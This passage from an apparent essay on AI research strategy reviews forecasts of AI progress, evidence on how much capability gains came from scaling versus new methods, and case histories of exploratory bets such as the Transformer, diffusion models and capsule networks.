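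The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million award each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution is confirmed, Todd's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1.

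Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed low scores would rise by a steady number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed a set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median was mostly close. The median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, against an actual score of 40.7%, and 60% for a test of simple computer use, against 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points. Todd was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, but his median forecast for revenue may prove too high.

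All of these people were forecasting more than the returns to scaling. Todd originally argued that four sources of progress would all continue: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and better software for running models as agents. Someone who had correctly predicted the growth in pretraining compute but ignored the other three would probably have been even further off.

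### The trend in the capability index

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI projected the faster trend using data from before Astra's release, so the autumn's models are a fair test of it. The projection for early September 2026 was 165, with a 90% range of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 169. For the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the projection was 168, with a range of about 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later that month.

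Progress may be accelerating again, possibly because AI is now helping with AI research. But Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable's score is only one data point, and that about one model in twenty should score above a 90% range even if the trend has not changed. Epoch AI also revised how it calculates the index that month, though this shifted stronger models' scores by only about a point on average.

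A forecast can fail badly when the method changes. Extending the older of the two trends to November 2026, for example, gives a score of about 146, which is 28 points too low.

### How much of the progress came from scaling

AI laboratories increased compute and changed their methods at the same time, so rising scores alone do not show that scaling a fixed method works. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The laboratories also introduced new training data, new model designs and reasoning training.

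A laboratory could separate the two effects by training four models, one for each combination of old or new method and old or new amount of compute. The return to scaling the old method is the gain from giving it more compute, and the return to innovation is the gain from using the new method with the old amount of compute. Some new methods help more when compute is larger, in which case part of the progress depends on both changes and can't be attributed to either alone.

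The leading laboratories don't seem to have published all four results for a frontier model. The most expensive would be a full-sized run of a method that the laboratory already knows is worse. Scaling laws can substitute for that run by estimating what the old method would have achieved with more compute. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Marin's model are good evidence of this kind, but mostly about loss.

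Families of models that differ mainly in size allow a rougher comparison of general ability. Meta and Alibaba each trained models of several sizes on about the same amount of data, so compute grew roughly in proportion to parameter count. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for two of these families.

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in index score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
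| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | 6 times | 20.0 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | 11 times | 12.0 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 9 times | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 6 times | 3.5 | 5 |

Every increase in size helped, so scaling raises general ability when the method stays nearly the same. The gains were smaller for larger models. If each tenfold increase adds 5 to 12 points, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 3 to 8 points a year. That could account for all of the older trend but only about a quarter to a half of the newer one.

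Even this may overstate how much larger training runs contributed. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4, and tripling the compute would explain only about 2 to 6 of those points. The rest presumably came from better methods and data, and from letting the model do more computation for each answer, which is itself a kind of scaling. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in one of the largest known runs, yet it scored almost exactly the same as o3, which came out three months earlier.

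These calculations are rough. The smallest Llama model's score has a 90% range of 104 to 121, and Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller ones, which makes the benefit of size look smaller than it was. Neither family had reasoning training, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at 110 as at 160. Astra scored 19 points more than GPT-5. At 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI would have needed about 50 times GPT-5's training compute to achieve that through scaling alone. This estimate is even less certain than the others, and OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used for either model.

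Epoch AI has also tried to estimate statistically how much of the improvement in its capabilities index came from compute and how much from better software, by combining the scores with estimates of each model's training compute. This is difficult because training compute and software quality both tend to rise over time, so the data contain few models that combine a lot of compute with old methods, or little compute with new ones. The timing of an acceleration is also only a rough guide to its cause. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a similar one in METR's time horizons to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those dates, in September 2024.

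Companies also buy compute for purposes other than running the same method at a larger size. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Much of that money has paid for experiments, including those that led to new methods. The success of companies with large compute budgets is therefore stronger evidence for having compute than for using it for the final training run.

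The research lead can avoid some of this confusion in her own records. Suppose she adds a new optimiser to her larger run, and the final loss is 2.38 instead of the 2.41 she had forecast for the current method. The optimiser would appear to have a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5, but 2.38 is within her forecast range of 2.36 to 2.46, so the current method might have done just as well. She can credit the optimiser only if it also beat a well-tuned baseline in her smaller runs.

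## How exploratory bets have turned out

One run can settle a scaling forecast, but the success rate of exploratory bets depends on which bets people count. More people can name the Transformer than a design that a laboratory tried for three months and dropped. Suppose a field tries 100 ideas and five succeed. If people remember every success but only one failure in twenty, they will recall five successes and about five failures, and conclude that about half of new ideas work.

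A fair record needs a list of ideas written down before anyone knew the results. Companies could compile one from their logs, which they seldom publish. *ArchSpace* points out that teams such as those behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi say little about the ideas they abandoned when they release new designs. It proposes a public register where researchers would first describe a change and a test plan, then post the result along with their failed trials.

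### Re-tests of published ideas

Until such a register fills up, the best substitute is to test many ideas that papers have reported as improvements, all in the same way. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did this with dozens of changes to the Transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They added each change to a 223-million-parameter model, kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly constant where they could, and used the same hyperparameters for nearly all of the changes. They then measured pretraining loss, performance on three language tasks after further training, and translation quality.

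Most of the changes gave little or no benefit. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 had a lower final loss than the baseline, and only six beat it on loss and all four tasks. Three of those six were closely related activation functions (the non-linear step inside each layer), and one was a simpler form of normalisation. The other two were mixtures of experts, which have many more parameters but use only some of them for each token.

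Narang and colleagues considered several ways their test might have been unfair. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. To see whether tuning would help, the team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that improvements often don't carry over from one codebase or task to another. However, a few more variants might have beaten the baseline if the team had tuned them all.

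Gated activation functions, the simpler normalisation and mixtures of experts did well in the test, and all are common in today's language models. But several of the successful ideas came from the codebase Narang's team was using, so those ideas may have had an advantage.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (May 2026). They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline and 19 modified versions on about 23 billion tokens each, then averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. They ran the baseline three times with different random starts to measure how much the average varied by chance. Six modifications appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven were too close to the baseline to call.

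With 19 comparisons, one or two can look good by luck. Two improvements remained after a correction for this, but one of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, changes how the model weighs earlier tokens and raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the methods separately, which may explain some of the failures, such as a method from the Kimi team that scored six points below the baseline.

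The formula for small samples would give the lead a base rate of 13% (7/53) from Narang's study and 10% (2/21) from Zhao's. Both are close to the 10% she estimated for optimisers from her own laboratory's record. Every idea in these studies had already looked good to its inventors, so the rate for untested ideas is probably lower. The successes were also small, and hardly any of the ideas were radical.

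Some useful ideas would fail such a test because the test is too small. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, partly to test Canon layers, which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the benefit had been too small to see. With one to two trillion tokens, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them at every model size. At 8 billion parameters, the layers reduced the training tokens needed by about 30%, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, not counting their small overhead.

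Each of those 8-billion-parameter runs took about 40,000 GPU-hours, so comparing two would use most of the 100,000 hours the lead might set aside for exploration. Allen-Zhu argues that she could use specially designed artificial tasks instead, because they had already revealed the benefit in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. This is promising, but Allen-Zhu developed both the tasks and the layers, so somebody else should try the tasks on unrelated ideas.

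Optimisers are another exception. Wen and colleagues had found that other optimisers' gains over AdamW shrank to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) used the same set-up to test a version of Muon that keeps the norm of the weight matrices fixed. It was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. A base rate of 10% is therefore a reason to test ideas with little compute, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular idea will do in a much longer run.

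### Four bets that paid off

The re-tests are fairer than case histories, but they can't show how a large success develops. The four case histories below are famous because the bets worked, so they provide no evidence about how often exploratory bets succeed.

| Idea | Early paper | Main funders | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 2018 to 2019 |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2022 |
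| Diffusion models | 2015 | Khan Academy, US Office of Naval Research, foundations | 2022 |
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | 2022 | Universities, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek | 2024 to 2025 |

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer in June 2017. Its eight authors, most of them at Google, wanted a better translation model. Older designs such as the LSTM read a sentence one word at a time, so they leave much of a chip's capacity for parallel calculation unused. A Transformer can process all the words together during training. The larger model in the paper trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours, and beat the best published English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The researchers expected the design to work for images, audio and video too. OpenAI used it to build the first GPT a year later, so Google's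 bet soon benefited a rival as well.

**Learning from human preferences.** In the same month, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent toward a goal that nobody can write as a formula. They presented it as safety work. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of the agent's behavior, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to get high scores from that network. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices.

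The first large attempt to use reinforcement learning from human feedback for summarising text, in 2019, produced models that mostly copied sentences from the article. But by 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

Diffusion models began in 2015, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley borrowed an idea from physics. They gradually added noise to images until nothing of the originals was left, then trained a network to reverse the process one step at a time. The images it produced were poor. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and two colleagues at Berkeley simplified the training and got results that rivalled the best methods. They noted that nobody had shown before that diffusion models could produce high-quality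 samples. Popular image generators based on diffusion, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, followed in 2022.

A company might reasonably have declined this bet. If each quarter's results count for 90% as much as the previous quarter's, the discount used earlier, then a result seven years away counts for about 5% as much as the same result today. A public funder or university can wait longer.

**Reasoning through reinforcement learning.** In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that asking a model to write out its steps improved its answers, but only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Two months later, a team from Stanford and Google published STaR, in which a model attempts problems, keeps the reasoning that leads to correct answers, and trains on it. STaR needs a model that already gets some answers right. GPT-2, an older model, could not begin improving this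 way, even on arithmetic.

OpenAI released its o1 preview in September 2024. In the company's tests, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a competition maths exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar method in January 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised its R1-Zero model's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Rewarding correct answers was an old idea, but the starting model had changed. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge credits new algorithms but adds that language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. The model's size also matters. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the exam, compared with 72.6% for a model of the same size trained through distillation.

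The method kept improving after it first worked. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early models such as o1 and R1 benefited from longer reasoning only up to the longest lengths reached in their training. Laboratories seem to have learned only in the past year or so how to make models keep benefiting well beyond those lengths.

### Three bets that did not

Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at Google introduced capsule networks in 2017, a few months after the Transformer. Hinton had been working on the idea since at least 2011. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents an object's position and angle as well as its presence, which should help a network recognise the object from a new viewpoint. The 2017 networks did very well on handwritten digits, but their error rate on a dataset of small colour photographs was 10.6%, about what ordinary networks had achieved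 when researchers first tried them on that dataset.

Researchers have given at least two reasons why capsules were not widely adopted. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, found that the calculations ran badly on chips and software built for ordinary networks. In 2023 a German team reported that many capsules stopped doing anything as networks got larger, so the networks did not form the intended hierarchy of parts and wholes. Better software might have solved the first problem, but the second suggests a flaw in the method itself.

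The neural Turing machine, which DeepMind introduced in 2014, gave a network a separate memory that it could learn to read and write. It learned to copy and sort lists, and a successor published in *Nature* in 2016 could plan routes on a map of the London Underground. But training was unstable, and Mark Collier and Joeran Beel reported in 2018 that public versions often failed to learn or to match the published results. The network also used its memory one step at a time, so it had the same speed problem as the LSTM. One part of the idea, looking things up by their content, is also central to the Transformer.

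In October 2019, OpenAI's robotics team got a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation, though it managed the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the work, said in 2021 that OpenAI had disbanded the team. He still believed in the approach, but said that robotics lacked the data available in other fields. OpenAI started hiring for robotics again in 2024, so it was probably right both to stop and to believe in the field's long-term potential.

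A funder who read the papers in late 2017 had some reason to prefer the Transformer to capsules. The Transformer had already beaten strong, well-tuned systems on a task people cared about, and it ran faster on existing chips. But diffusion models would have failed both tests in 2015, so a funder who applied them strictly would have missed one of the four successes.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

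Case histories can't show how much each success contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for pretraining in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that new methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then looked for the methods responsible.

First, they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its activation function, normalisation or optimiser. Most changes gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding rough published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers brought the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

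They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The gain from switching therefore changes with compute:

gain ∝ C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

Here C is the compute the old method would use. The exponent is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, that advantage grew from 7.9 to 29. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer, which suggests that later refinements help by about the same factor at any size.

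Extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

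Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated using logarithms. The first two changes account for 88% of the total, or ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360). The rebalancing is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to Kaplan's scaling law.

In Gundlach's experiments, the Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in models that a student could train. A small pilot would therefore have chosen the right design, though it would have underestimated the Transformer's eventual value by a factor of about 45. This complicates the earlier worry that a small pilot would have missed the Transformer.

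### How far to trust the breakdown

The models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the method extends the curves by around five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the curves' coefficients fixed instead. The two largest changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than any of their estimated gains.

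Researchers could also dispute the baseline. Gundlach's team tuned the LSTM's learning rate and found that one layer worked better than two, but they acknowledge that more tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale. The field spent years learning to train large Transformers but abandoned LSTMs before doing the same for them. The figure for rebalancing assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then switched to Hoffmann's, but many may not have done exactly that.

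Gundlach and colleagues probably err the other way on mixtures of experts, which they count as a twofold gain at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain at about sevenfold and twentyfold at large scale, and still growing. If those studies are right, even more of the progress depends on scale.

The study also leaves out most of the effect of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes only 3.7. They scored the models on fairly easy questions, and note that careful filtering may help large models less. Much of that data work was steady engineering, so it doesn't support the view that progress comes from a few brilliant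 bets or from scaling alone.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes considers a recent program that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and more efficient software (2.5-fold). The comparison excludes the largest bet, the Transformer, because GPT-2 already used it. Apart from the Transformer, he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 amount to perhaps a factor of ten.

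The choice of baseline also changes how fast progress appears. Gundlach's modern mixture-of-experts models improve by about 63% a year as compute grows when measured against the LSTM, but have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary modern Transformer. A laboratory that keeps using an old baseline can therefore credit this year's researchers with the growing benefit of the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

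Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests checking for this by measuring the gain from this year's method at last year's compute. In one of his invented examples, the gain is 2.5 measured this way and about 3 measured at this year's larger size. He thinks the difference is usually small for companies that compare their methods every few months.

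### Why exploration and scaling need each other

If Gundlach's estimates are even roughly right, new methods and more compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when a laboratory has more of the other. Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the reducible loss with the LSTM's exponent and about 19% with the Transformer's. Halving that loss would take about 31,000 times more compute with the LSTM and about 1,700 times more with the Transformer. A company that had not explored new methods in 2017 would have got a much lower return on the chips it bought afterwards.

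Exploratory research also depends on scaling. A laboratory that discovered the Transformer but never trained a large one would have gained a factor of eight and missed most of the remaining gains. Reasoning training needed base models that were already good, and the benefit of Canon layers became visible only with a trillion training tokens. Patel and Han make a related point about their low figure for model recipes. Much of the work on model design has let laboratories use more compute, by keeping very large runs stable or fitting them into memory, and small experiments don't measure that benefit.

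Scale can change which version of a method is best. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, over more than 1,200 runs. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to reduce noise in the learning signal, while GRPO does not use one. The critic was worthwhile at small compute budgets, but at large ones GRPO could match PPO with less training compute. A laboratory that chose between the two methods years ago using small runs should compare them again.

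The rebalancing of parameters and data doesn't fit neatly into either scaling or exploratory research. Hoffmann and colleagues measured scaling more carefully and found a mistake. Most managers would call that scaling research, and it produced no new kind of model, but nobody could have forecast the payoff from the curve they were checking. If the rebalancing counts as scaling research, the share of progress that came from a new design falls from 88% to 72%. The lead should probably fund some work of this kind however she classifies it, since it can improve every later run.

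Although scaling and exploratory research compete for the same hours within a single quarter, they complement each other over several years. A laboratory planning to buy ten times more compute therefore has a stronger reason to explore now, because its discoveries will apply to larger runs.

### Whether scaling would have found them anyway

Someone who favours scaling could accept all of this and still argue that researchers would have found the important ideas anyway. Forethought makes a version of this argument. The advantage of a method that suits large scale grows with compute, so researchers need less skill to notice it. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100.

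The rebalancing supports this reply, because researchers corrected the mistake soon after it began to matter. Byrnes suggests that the correction came as late as 2022 partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

Diffusion models are evidence against this reply. Between 2015 and 2020 they lacked a better training method, and Ho's team could train its small-image model in under 11 hours on hardware similar to eight GPUs, so it isn't clear that larger budgets would have produced the idea sooner. The reply also assumes that somebody keeps trying new designs as compute grows. A laboratory that worked only on its current method would have enough chips to detect a better method's advantage but would never run the experiment.

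The reply is still a good reason to value a discovery by the head start it gives rather than by its permanent benefit. Suppose the research lead spends all of her $8 million a year on training. Using the earlier formula for pricing a breakthrough, a compute-equivalent gain of 3 would be worth roughly $10.7 million to her if others found the method after two years, and $2.7 million if they found it after six months.
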